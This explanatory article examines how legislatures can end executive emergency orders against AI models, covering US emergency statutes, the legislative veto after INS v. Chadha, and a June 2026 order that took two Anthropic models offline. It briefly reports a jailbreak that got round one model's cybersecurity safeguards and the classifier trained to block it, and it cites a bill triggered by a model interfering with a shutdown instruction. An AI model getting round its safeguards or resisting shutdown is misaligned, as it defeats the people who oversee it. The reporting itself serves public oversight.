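# Legislative termination and veto of executive emergency action on AI

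## What does it mean for a legislature to undo emergency action on AI?

An emergency action on AI is a binding step that the executive branch takes quickly against an AI system or the companies that build and run it. The executive uses powers it already holds and does not wait for a new vote of the legislature. For example, it might order a company to take a model offline or bar foreign customers from using it. A reversal right is any legal power of the legislature to end or cancel such an action once it has begun. The main existing reversal rights come from general laws on national emergencies and civil contingencies and were not designed with AI in mind. They differ greatly in how much a majority of legislators can achieve with them.

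The executive can act quickly because the legislature has already authorized it to. Passing a statute usually takes months, so legislatures write broad powers into law in advance and let the executive decide when to use them. *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers*, Healy's testimony for the libertarian Cato Institute, cites a Brennan Center count of more than 130 statutory powers that a US president can unlock by declaring a national emergency. Most require little more than a signature on the declaration. Government action can also leave companies very little time to respond. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with a US government letter restricting two of its models, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, an account by the law firm Spencer Fane.

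Delegation on this scale leaves legislators with a dilemma, which Justice Byron White described in 1983 when he dissented from the Supreme Court decision that struck down the legislative veto, one kind of reversal right. *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) summarizes his argument that without the veto, Congress must either try to write laws specific enough for every future circumstance, which White thought hopeless, or give up its law-making function to the executive. A reversal right offers a way round this, since legislators can delegate broadly if they can take back a particular use of the power. A UK Parliament committee that examined the Covid-19 laws held that emergency powers are "lent, not granted" by the legislature. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, Frazier (2026) sees a particular risk with AI that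 fear of catastrophe will make officials' use of emergency powers normal before any emergency has happened.

### The powers behind an AI emergency order

The US government would need a suitable statute to act against an AI system at short notice. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveys the candidates, which vary in how well they fit.

Restricting access to a model is the easiest case. Export-control regulations allow the Commerce Department to require a licence before a company shares controlled software with foreigners, including those inside the United States. The department can do this through an is-informed letter, a non-public notice to one company that it needs a licence for a given activity. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. The department sent one to the chipmaker Nvidia in August 2022. During a declared national emergency,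 the president can also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block transactions involving a foreign country or national. It is unclear whether that act's exception for "informational materials" protects transfers of model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model.

To commandeer computing capacity, the president would rely on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. Title I lets the president make companies put government contracts ahead of private ones and "allocate" materials, services and facilities for national defence, which in a crisis might include cloud computing. But LawAI points out that no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and Lawfare has described a dispute over whether the government can compel a company to supply a product it does not already make.

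Closing data centres or taking control of them would be harder to justify legally. The most likely basis is section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which in a war or national emergency covers devices that emit radio-frequency radiation and could serve as navigational aids. These arguably include most servers. No president has used the power, and LawAI doubts that one would use it for AI oversight.

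Express US powers to order a model offline outright exist only as proposals. On 23 November 2026, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* listed plans in California and in Congress, none of which had become law. The most detailed is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a shutdown if, for example, a model interfered with a lawful shutdown instruction or its unintended conduct killed at least ten people. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Congress would receive a report, but the bill does not provide for a vote on whether the order should continue. In Britain, the nearest equivalent is the government's power to make emergency regulations, which the Cabinet Office's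 *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* describes as a last resort.

The choice of statute matters because the legislature can reverse only actions taken under powers to which it has attached a reversal right. Ending a national emergency cuts off the powers that depend on the declaration but does not affect orders that never needed one.

### Five tools for taking power back

A **termination resolution** is a joint resolution that ends a national emergency under the US National Emergencies Act. Both houses of Congress pass it and send it to the president, who can sign or veto it. Just Security's *Time to Rehabilitate the Legislative Veto* (2019) explains that simple majorities in both houses could originally end an emergency without facing a presidential veto. Congress changed the rule in 1985.

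That earlier version was a **legislative veto**, a statutory power to cancel executive action without the president's signature. Depending on the statute, one house, both houses or a single committee could use it. When both houses act together, they use a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. Concurrent resolutions have not been able to bind the executive since the 1983 ruling.

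With an **approval deadline**, the executive's action lapses on a set day unless the legislature votes for it. Under section 27 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, British emergency regulations lapse seven days after a minister lays them before Parliament unless each House approves them. The two Houses can also vote to end or amend the regulations sooner.

A **sunset** is a date on which the power itself expires, however the executive has used it. Congress re-enacted the Defense Production Act in 2019 for six years, so the executive needed Congress again to keep the power beyond September 2025. National emergencies in the United States also expire after a year, but that deadline doesn't give legislators the same leverage. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the president can continue an emergency without their approval by publishing a notice and sending it to Congress.

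Finally, a **report-and-wait rule** requires the executive to notify the legislature and then wait a set time, such as 45 days, before acting. It applies before the action, so it doesn't reverse anything. It belongs with the others because it serves the same purpose and because Congress can allow interim measures during the wait. For example, the president can in some circumstances temporarily withhold money while Congress considers a proposal to cancel the spending. A similar rule for AI might let the executive suspend a model briefly but require it to wait before imposing a longer suspension.

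In law, undoing an emergency action mostly means stopping it from continuing, because none of these tools reverses what was already done. A termination resolution leaves completed actions and penalties already incurred in place. The British act likewise preserves anything done under regulations before they lapse, and it still allows ministers to make new regulations.

### What separates a strong right from a weak one

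Four variables account for most of the difference between these tools.

The most important difference between the ways a legislature can undo emergency action is what happens if it doesn't vote. Under a disapproval rule, executive action stands unless the legislature votes against it. Termination resolutions and legislative vetoes both work this way. Under an approval deadline, the action lapses unless the legislature votes for it in time.

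A joint resolution needs only a simple majority in each house if the president is willing to sign it. If the president vetoes it, two-thirds of those voting in each house must vote to override. The house where the measure began votes first, and if the override fails there, the other house does not vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate* (2026).

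How long legislative review takes is harder to work out from a statute than it looks. The National Emergencies Act gives a committee 15 calendar days to report a termination resolution and the full chamber three more days to vote. The other chamber then gets the same time, for a total of 36 days even if both pass identical texts. After that, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to decide whether to veto the resolution. Congress can go faster, but either chamber can also vote to set the timetable aside. The British period of seven days is far shorter, though it runs from the day the minister lays the regulations before Parliament, not the day the minister makes them. Some American review periods count only days when Congress is in session, so a long recess can make a short period last much longer.

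Finally, a legislature's right to reverse emergency action depends on who can force a vote. The right is weak if party leaders must first find time for a debate, because those leaders may be the executive's allies. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) describes how that act deals with this problem. If a House committee has not reported a termination resolution after 15 days, a motion to take the resolution out of the committee's hands is allowed and has priority over other business. In the Senate, the committee loses the resolution automatically. An approval deadline largely removes the problem, since the executive needs the vote and has a strong incentive to arrange it.

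### A shutdown order that 55% of legislators oppose

Suppose the executive orders a model offline, the president wants the order to continue, and 55% of each chamber of Congress objects. If everyone votes, that is about 240 of the 435 representatives and 55 of the 100 senators.

Under a disapproval rule with a presidential veto, both chambers pass a resolution against the order and the president vetoes it. Overriding the veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so the objectors are 50 votes short in the House and 12 short in the Senate. Galemore (2001) notes in *Congressional Overrides of Presidential Vetoes* that one vote more than a third in either chamber is enough to sustain a veto. Here that means 146 representatives or 34 senators, and the president has far more than that in both chambers, so the model stays offline.

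Majorities of this size have failed to override vetoes. On 30 April 1996 the House voted 234 to 188 to override President Clinton's veto of a foreign affairs bill, but that 55% majority fell 48 votes short. The example also understates the objectors' difficulty, because it assumes that the Senate can reach a final vote. Ordinary Senate rules require 60 votes to close a debate, so without a special fast-track procedure 55 senators might never get as far as the veto.

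If the same legislators had a two-house veto, the order would end, because a simple majority in each chamber is enough and the president has no part in the decision. The order would also end under an approval deadline. Its supporters need a majority to approve it and have only 45%, so it would lapse at the deadline whether or not anyone called a vote.

If both chambers split evenly, the vote might be 217 to 217 in the House, with one member absent, and 50 to 50 in the Senate. A motion in the House needs more than half of those voting to pass (Congressional Research Service, 2008), so a tied motion fails. A resolution of disapproval therefore fails without a presidential veto, and so does the two-house veto, which defeated the order when 55% objected. Under an approval deadline, the motion to approve fails and the order lapses. The vice-president can break the Senate tie and would presumably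 back the president, but the tied House vote is enough to defeat approval.

| Rule | The order ends if | 55% of each chamber object | Both chambers tie | Nobody votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval rule with presidential veto | at least two-thirds of those voting in both chambers object | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Two-house legislative veto | more than half in both chambers object | Ends | Stands | Stands |
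| One-house legislative veto | more than half in either chamber object | Ends | Stands | Stands |
| Approval deadline | at least half in either chamber refuse approval | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses |

The other two tools would help the 55% less directly. With a sunset, they would have to wait for the underlying power to expire and could then refuse to renew it. A report-and-wait rule would give them time to object, but if the executive went ahead anyway, they would need a new law to stop it, which would require the same two-thirds vote.

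An approval deadline is not necessarily the better rule, because a deadlocked legislature would put a dangerous model back online. The Congressional Research Service also warns that competing business can delay or prevent a vote on a measure that Congress supports in principle, so a sound order could lapse because Congress did not vote in time. How much that risk matters depends on whether it seems worse to keep a safe model offline for too long or to release a dangerous one too soon, and the answer will vary from order to order.

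The example also assumes a president determined to keep the order, and some are not. A new president may not want to defend a predecessor's decision, or the order may come from an agency outside the president's direct control. Sometimes a president who could veto a resolution decides that doing so would be too politically damaging. In all of these cases, a simple majority in each chamber may be enough under any of the rules in the table. But the executive might well have withdrawn the order in these cases without a vote.

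A right to reverse an emergency order on AI is therefore of little use unless the legislature can vote before the order has done most of the harm its opponents fear, and can win against an executive that wants to continue. The National Emergencies Act does badly on both counts, because its timetable can take up to 36 days and the president will probably veto the result. A seven-day approval deadline does well against a determined executive, but whether it comes soon enough depends on how much damage a week offline can do.

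## What could Congress do when two AI models were shut off in June 2026?

Congress could do very little that had legal force when a Commerce Department order took two of Anthropic's models offline on 12 June 2026. It had no right to reverse actions taken under the power the department used, so it could have ended the order only by passing a new law. Members asked questions instead. The department lifted the order after 18 days, once it had reached a settlement with the company.

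### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was meant for the general public and had safeguards to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

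Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

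Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 pm Eastern they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, according to a source at Anthropic cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In the Axios account, the deadline came by phone, hours before any written order, whereas Spencer Fane describes the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the government's letter.

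The letter arrived at 5:21 pm. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The order still allowed Americans to use both models. But export controls also apply to foreigners inside the United States, so it covered foreign users living there and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. They were offline by about 10 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

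### The disputed facts

Lutnick gave Anthropic a legal ground for the order but few facts. He wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what had made the risk urgent. Anthropic concluded from its conversations with officials that the Amazon jailbreak was the cause.

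Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws Fable 5 found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases of advanced models.

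After two weeks of testing, Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It added that every other model it tested could do the same, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter backing its position.

The administration saw the jailbreak as far more serious. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said it could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out both positions and concludes that the facts were still unclear. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to act. Anthropic also said the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release,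 while officials complained that the company had released the model knowing a jailbreak was possible.

To decide whether to reverse the order, Congress would have needed to settle at least two of these disputes. If weaker models could do everything the jailbroken Fable 5 did, taking it offline protected nobody. If Anthropic had been willing to fix the problem, a short pause might have been enough. Most members had no way of judging either point in the first week.

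### The power behind the letter

The order was a non-public "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). It had never before used one to cut off access to an AI model.

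Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the U.S. Code, comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

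Neither provision fits the order well. The first applies to technology that the government has already identified as essential to national security, through a process involving several departments and a public comment period. The second concerns particular countries, but the order covered all foreigners, including citizens of close allies.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Users send a prompt and receive an answer, but they don't receive the model itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department took the view in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the department's apparent reading "a considerable stretch".

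Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and finds the legal framework at least plausible, since an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might itself count as controlled technology. But on that theory, banning all foreign access makes sense only if the model's safeguards cannot stop such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

Jeffrey Kessler, the department's under secretary responsible for export controls, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, not is-informed letters. That may be right about licensing, but it does not explain how the models had passed through the separate process for identifying emerging technologies.

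### Why no reversal right applied

A termination resolution would have had no national emergency to end, because the 2018 act does not require the declaration of one. The act is the permanent legal basis for US export rules, as Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) explains.

Before 2018, the export rules did depend on a declared emergency, because the government kept them in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In principle, Congress could have removed their legal basis by ending the emergency, although this would have put the whole system of export controls at risk to undo one order. Congress gave up that option in 2018, when it gave the rules a permanent legal basis. Even if a termination resolution had been available, its 36-day timetable was twice as long as the shutdown.

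The Congressional Review Act of 1996 looks more promising. It lets Congress cancel an agency's rule by joint resolution and gives the resolution a fast track through the Senate. The 2018 act exempts export controls from several parts of administrative law, but the U.S. Code does not list the Congressional Review Act among them.

The obstacle to using the Congressional Review Act is its definition of a rule, which excludes any rule "of particular applicability". A letter to one named company about two of its products almost certainly falls within that exclusion. Members could have argued that the order was in effect a general rule because it affected hundreds of millions of users. They could also have asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, for its opinion.

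Winning that argument would not have helped much. If a Senate committee does not act on a resolution, 30 senators can force it out of committee, but they must wait until 20 calendar days after Congress receives the rule or the agency publishes it. If that wait had started on 12 June, it would have ended on 2 July, the day after the models came back online. The president could also have vetoed the resolution.

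The 2018 act gives Congress information but no vote. The department must report on its emerging-technology controls to eight congressional committees at least every 180 days, which is ten times as long as the shutdown lasted. The president must also tell two committees in advance about proposed changes to the export regulations, but an is-informed letter does not change the regulations, so it requires no such notice.

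Congress's remaining option was an ordinary bill to lift the controls, which would have had no fast track and would have faced the same veto. Press coverage of the dispute mentions no such bill. The most relevant pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, had passed the House in January, but it would have strengthened the department's position by extending export controls to remote access.

### What Congress did instead

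| Date | Days after the order | In Congress | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | 0 | – | Anthropic receives the order and disables both models |
| 16 June | 4 | Members give their first reactions | Talks reach an impasse |
| 18 June | 6 | Four House members send questions to Lutnick | – |
| 23 June | 11 | – | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | 14 | The members' deadline for a reply | Commerce allows some US organizations to use Mythos 5 |
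| 30 June | 18 | – | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 14 July | 32 | A House committee questions Kessler | – |
| 23 July | 41 | A member introduces the AI Kill Switch Act | – |

Four days into the shutdown, some of the members of Congress best placed to judge the order still did not know the reasons for it. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order* (2026) found no sign of a united response. It reported that Senator Mike Rounds, the Republican chair of the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, said he had not had a briefing and would withhold judgement. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, criticized the order as ad hoc. The committee's Republican chair, Andrew Garbarino, said the administration was right to treat advanced cyber capabilities as a security issue, but warned against putting American companies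 and allies at a disadvantage. Even if Congress had had a right to reverse the order, it is far from clear that either chamber would have used it that week.

The most substantial response came on 18 June, when two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026), they asked which laws the department was relying on and whether it had followed the required process for identifying emerging technologies. They also asked whether other models had the same capabilities and what evidence supported the finding of a military intelligence risk. Several questions were about how the shutdown might end, including who in the administration could restore access and on what criteria.

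The four members had to piece together the order's legal basis from "publicly available accounts and discussions with relevant experts". Bloomberg had published the letter two days earlier, but the government had still given no official explanation, according to Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*. Legislators will find it hard to use a right to reverse an order if they cannot read it, and without the leak Congress might have taken even longer to work out which power the department had used.

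The members asked for a reply by 26 June. That day, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which let a list of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. He credited progress in the talks with Anthropic, and the published accounts of those talks describe no role for Congress, though the timing might suggest that congressional pressure had worked.

Members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked Kessler about the letter at a hearing on his agency's budget on 14 July, two weeks after the order had ended. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks. He would not confirm whether Jassy had raised concerns with the White House.

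The budget did give the committee's members some leverage. Kessler's agency wanted to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, and Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine its policies rather than pay for more enforcement. But threatening to withhold next year's money is a slow way to influence an order that takes effect the same evening.

### Negotiation ended the order

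Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by the Sunday after the shutdown and met Commerce officials the next day. The talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. Later in the month Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept a lower profile. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026).

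The first concession, on 26 June, restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and let foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic use it. Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognize the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The department's own testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, that is awkward for the government, because the old safeguards were in place when Lutnick issued the order.

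Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, so some accounts count 19 days instead of 18. S&P Global describes the order as only "partially reversed". That is understandable, because most of Mythos 5's intended users still had to wait after the controls formally ended, while Anthropic worked with the government to widen access.

In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The exact terms are not public. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Commerce can bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

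The talks were faster than any vote Congress could realistically have held, which is the best argument for leaving such disputes to the executive and the company. But only those two parties had a say. Legion LegalTech, a Californian software company with developers in Canada, had built its product on Anthropic's models and could only turn to the courts. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company sued on 23 June and said it would ask for an injunction.

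Legion argued that the order went beyond the 2018 act and violated the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the usual basis for challenging agency decisions. The APA claim looks difficult because Congress exempted export controls from the APA's judicial review provisions. Legion also relied on the protection for "informational materials" in emergency sanctions law. Harvard Law Review treats the export rules as lacking this protection, but section 4817 bars controls on anything covered by the sanctions law's exceptions, so the argument may be stronger than it looks. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued.

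The settlement also left the government free to use the same power against another company. At the July hearing, the Democrat Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next AI developer cooperate when the president's June executive order on AI had set up only a voluntary system for testing models before release. Kessler replied that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

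## Why did the Supreme Court strike down the legislative veto, and what may Congress still use?

The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983 because cancelling an executive decision changes people's legal rights, and the Constitution allows Congress to do that only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Congress can still demand reports, make the executive wait before acting, pass a joint resolution of disapproval, require its own approval for an action or set an expiry date. If the president wants an action to continue, only the last two can end it without a two-thirds vote to override a veto.

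### A bargain between presidents and Congress

In 1929, President Herbert Hoover offered Congress a say over his plans to reorganize the federal government in return for the authority to carry them out. The resulting 1932 law let either house reject a plan by a simple majority vote. Within a year Hoover had doubts, and his attorney general advised him that letting one house disapprove administrative acts raised "a grave question" about the whole provision, according to the Congressional Research Service.

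The veto spread anyway because it helped presidents get powers that Congress might otherwise have refused them. During the Second World War, Congress passed more than 30 statutes that gave the executive new powers subject to a legislative veto. Under the Lend-Lease Act of 1941, for example, the two houses could end the president's authority by concurrent resolution. Franklin Roosevelt signed the act without objecting in public, although he privately believed this provision was unconstitutional.

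By 1975 Congress had written 295 veto procedures into 196 statutes, according to a count cited in the Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983). It had passed 89 of those statutes since 1970, as it tried to regain control over war, spending and national emergencies. A veto in the Export Administration Act of 1979 let the two houses cancel a Commerce Department curb on exports, but only for agricultural commodities.

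Congress did use these powers. It rejected 23 of the 115 reorganization plans that presidents submitted, and one house or the other blocked 65 presidential decisions to delay spending.

### Six names on an unprinted resolution

The case that ended the legislative veto concerned a deportation, not an emergency. Jagdish Rai Chadha, a Kenyan-born man with a British passport, came to the United States on a student visa in 1966 and stayed after it expired in 1972. Immigration law allowed the attorney general to suspend a deportation that would cause extreme hardship. An immigration judge granted Chadha a suspension in June 1974, and the government reported it to Congress, where either house could veto it.

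Nothing happened for a year and a half, until the chairman of the House immigration subcommittee introduced a resolution against Chadha and five other people on 12 December 1975, a week before the deadline. He told the House that his committee had reviewed 340 cases and that these six did not meet the hardship test. The House passed the resolution four days later without a debate, a recorded vote or a printed copy for members to read.

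The legislators may not have understood what their resolution did. When the chairman brought a similar one a year earlier, a colleague asked whether it contradicted any decision by the attorney general. The chairman said no, although such resolutions were meant to overrule the attorney general.

Chadha challenged the veto in court, and the immigration service agreed with him that it was unconstitutional, so the House and Senate had to defend it themselves. The Supreme Court ruled for Chadha on 23 June 1983. Six justices joined the majority opinion, Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result for a different reason, and Justices Byron White and William Rehnquist dissented.

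### Why the House's vote counted as legislation

Chief Justice Warren Burger's majority opinion starts from the text of the Constitution. Article I gives all legislative power to a Congress of two houses and requires presentment, meaning every bill must go to the president before it becomes law. Presentment also applies to every "Order, Resolution, or Vote" that needs the agreement of both houses. The framers added those words because James Madison feared that Congress would avoid the president's veto by calling a law something else.

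The majority looked at what the House's resolution did, whatever its label, to decide whether it was legislation. It was, because it had "the purpose and effect of altering the legal rights, duties ..." outside Congress. The vote ended Chadha's permission to stay in the country and required the attorney general to deport him.

The majority gave two reasons for this conclusion. First, without the veto provision, Congress could have forced the deportation only by passing a law, if it could have done so at all. Second, the Constitution lists when one house may act alone with binding force, such as when the House impeaches or the Senate approves treaties, and the list does not include a general power to cancel executive decisions.

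Congress therefore had to abide by its delegation of power until it changed the law. The majority accepted that the veto was convenient, but said the framers had valued other things above efficiency.

A vote to cancel an order against an AI model would fail the same test because it would change the legal position of people outside Congress. It would restore the company's right to offer the model and remove the department's power to stop it.

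White objected in his dissent that executive agencies also change people's legal rights, by making rules and issuing orders, without a vote in either house. If Congress can give an agency that power, he argued, it is hard to see why Congress cannot keep a check on how the agency uses it. The majority answered that an agency can act only within the limits of a statute, and that courts can enforce those limits. White pointed out that court review offered little protection in Chadha's own case, because nobody had both a reason and a right to appeal a decision to let him stay.

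### Two narrower ways to decide the case

Powell thought the majority had ruled far too broadly. In his view, the House had acted as a court when it decided that six named people did not meet a legal standard, and it had given them no hearing or lawyer. He thought this was enough to decide the case, and a ruling on that ground would have left most other legislative vetoes in place.

Powell's reasoning might have allowed a veto over emergency orders. He worried about legislators taking rights away from individuals, and he saw less danger when Congress gives particular people relief or benefits through its spending. A vote to free a company from an order is closer to relief than to punishment. Even so, Chadha's case shows the risk of voting quickly, since members who must vote on a shutdown order within days may understand it no better than the House understood its resolution in 1975.

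Justice White would have upheld the veto. He argued that the attorney general's suspension was a proposal to change Chadha's status, and that the change became final only if neither house objected. In his view, the executive, the House and the Senate all had to agree before anything changed, as they do for a bill. The majority replied that this would let Congress enact the executive's proposals by staying silent.

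This argument would have done little to support vetoes of emergency orders, even if the Court had accepted it. A suspension of deportation became final only after Congress had time to object, whereas an order to take a model offline takes effect immediately. Vetoing that order would change the existing legal position, so the veto is harder to describe as a refusal to approve a proposal.

White's practical objections have held up better. He wrote that Congress would become "a think tank or debating society" if it could only hold hearings and investigations, and that a law passed after the executive has acted often comes too late to undo the damage. Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly wrote in the 2026 case on President Trump's tariffs that "retrieving a lost power is no easy business in our constitutional order", a passage quoted in Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto!!*

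Weitzman, in *Back to Good*, argues that *Chadha* should bar Congress from vetoing regulatory decisions but not political ones, so that it could still veto the latter, for example by voting to end a national emergency. He concedes that the Supreme Court would probably disagree. Congress should therefore assume that *Chadha* applies to vetoes of emergency action on AI.

### Striking the veto but keeping the power

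When a court finds part of a statute unconstitutional, it must decide whether the rest can stand. For emergency powers, this question, known as severability, matters as much as the ruling on the veto itself.

Suppose Congress lets the executive take AI models offline for as long as it thinks necessary, but allows the two houses to cancel any order by concurrent resolution. A court would strike down the cancellation right. If it left the rest of the statute in force, the executive would keep an open-ended shutdown power with no check on it, which Congress never voted for. If it found that the two provisions can't be separated, it would strike down the shutdown power too, and the executive might have nothing to use against a dangerous model.

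In *Chadha*, the majority severed the veto from the immigration act, which had a clause keeping the rest in force if a court struck down any part of it. The majority also thought Congress would not have wanted to go back to deciding each case by a separate bill. In the 1930s, the House once spent more than five hours on four such bills without finishing any of them.

Rehnquist, joined by White, interpreted the history in the opposite way. Congress had repeatedly refused to let the executive suspend deportations on its own, and had insisted on some form of control for more than 40 years. Rehnquist concluded that if the veto was struck down, the power to suspend had to be struck down too.

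Four years later, the Supreme Court's *Alaska Airlines, Inc. v. Brock* made severance the likely outcome in other cases. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 required airlines to give hiring preference to workers who had lost their jobs through deregulation. The Labor Department could make rules for the scheme, subject to a veto by either house. A trial court struck down the whole scheme because of the veto, but the Supreme Court removed only the veto and kept the rest.

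The decision was unanimous, but its reasoning applies poorly to emergency powers. The Supreme Court stressed that Congress had given the Labor Department little discretion and had hardly discussed the veto. Emergency statutes often give the executive broad discretion, and Congress may have agreed to them because of the veto. A court following the same reasoning might well refuse to sever a veto from an emergency power.

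Courts have still usually severed the veto and kept the rest of the law. In a 1985 ruling on federal pay, according to a Justice Department brief, the challengers lost because they could not show that Congress would have refused to pass the law without its veto. The main exception is *City of New Haven v. United States* (1987), in which a federal appeals court held that the president's power to delay spending was invalid without the one-house veto attached to it.

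The National Emergencies Act might have become another exception. Weitzman cites several writers from the 1980s who thought a court would probably strike down the act's legislative veto and the emergency power together. Congress removed that risk in 1985 by replacing the legislative veto with a joint resolution, but presidents kept the emergency power and could now veto attempts to end its use.

Yale Journal on Regulation's *Severability, Checks & Balances, and Executive Power* criticizes the case-by-case approach. A court may reasonably conclude that Congress would have passed a particular statute without its veto, but it is much harder to believe that Congress would have given up its checks in all of these statutes at once.

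Congress can reduce the danger by including an inseverability clause, which provides that the executive's power ends if a court strikes down the check on it. A 1986 law on Washington's airports had such a clause. These clauses give the executive a reason to defend the check, but one lawsuit could then remove an emergency power just when the government needs it.

### No way round through committees or auditors

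Within a few years the courts had closed off the most obvious alternatives to the one-house veto.

Two weeks after *Chadha*, the Supreme Court upheld the ruling in *Consumers Union v. FTC* against a two-house veto over Federal Trade Commission rules. The case established that even a veto by both houses is invalid without presentment to the president. It also meant that this requirement applies to vetoes over independent agencies, which are outside the president's direct control.

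*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) concerned a law that gave budget-cutting decisions to the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office and whom Congress can remove. The Supreme Court held that an officer under Congress's control cannot carry out the laws. It wrote that "once Congress makes its choice in enacting legislation, its participation ends," and that Congress can then control how its law is carried out only indirectly, by passing new legislation.

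In 1991, the Supreme Court struck down the airports law's board of nine members of Congress, who could reject the airports authority's decisions while supposedly acting as individual airport users. Congress then replaced the board's veto with a power to make recommendations. If the authority rejected one, it had to report to Congress and wait up to 60 days. An appeals court struck that down too, because Congress still controlled the board in practice and the board could choose to delay the authority's plans.

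Congress therefore cannot give a committee, its auditors or a panel of its members the power to lift an AI emergency order. It may have slightly more freedom to require that an order be paused. When a company that has lost a government contract complains to the Comptroller General, the agency must normally stop work on the contract until the Comptroller General resolves the complaint, which can now take up to 100 days. Two appeals courts upheld an earlier version of this rule, partly because the pause was short and the agency could continue the contract in compelling circumstances. A later court added that an outside company, not Congress, starts the process.

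A similar rule might let an AI company pause an order against it while an auditor reviewed the facts. But if the agency could override the pause for urgent reasons, it would almost certainly do so in an emergency.

### The tools that survived

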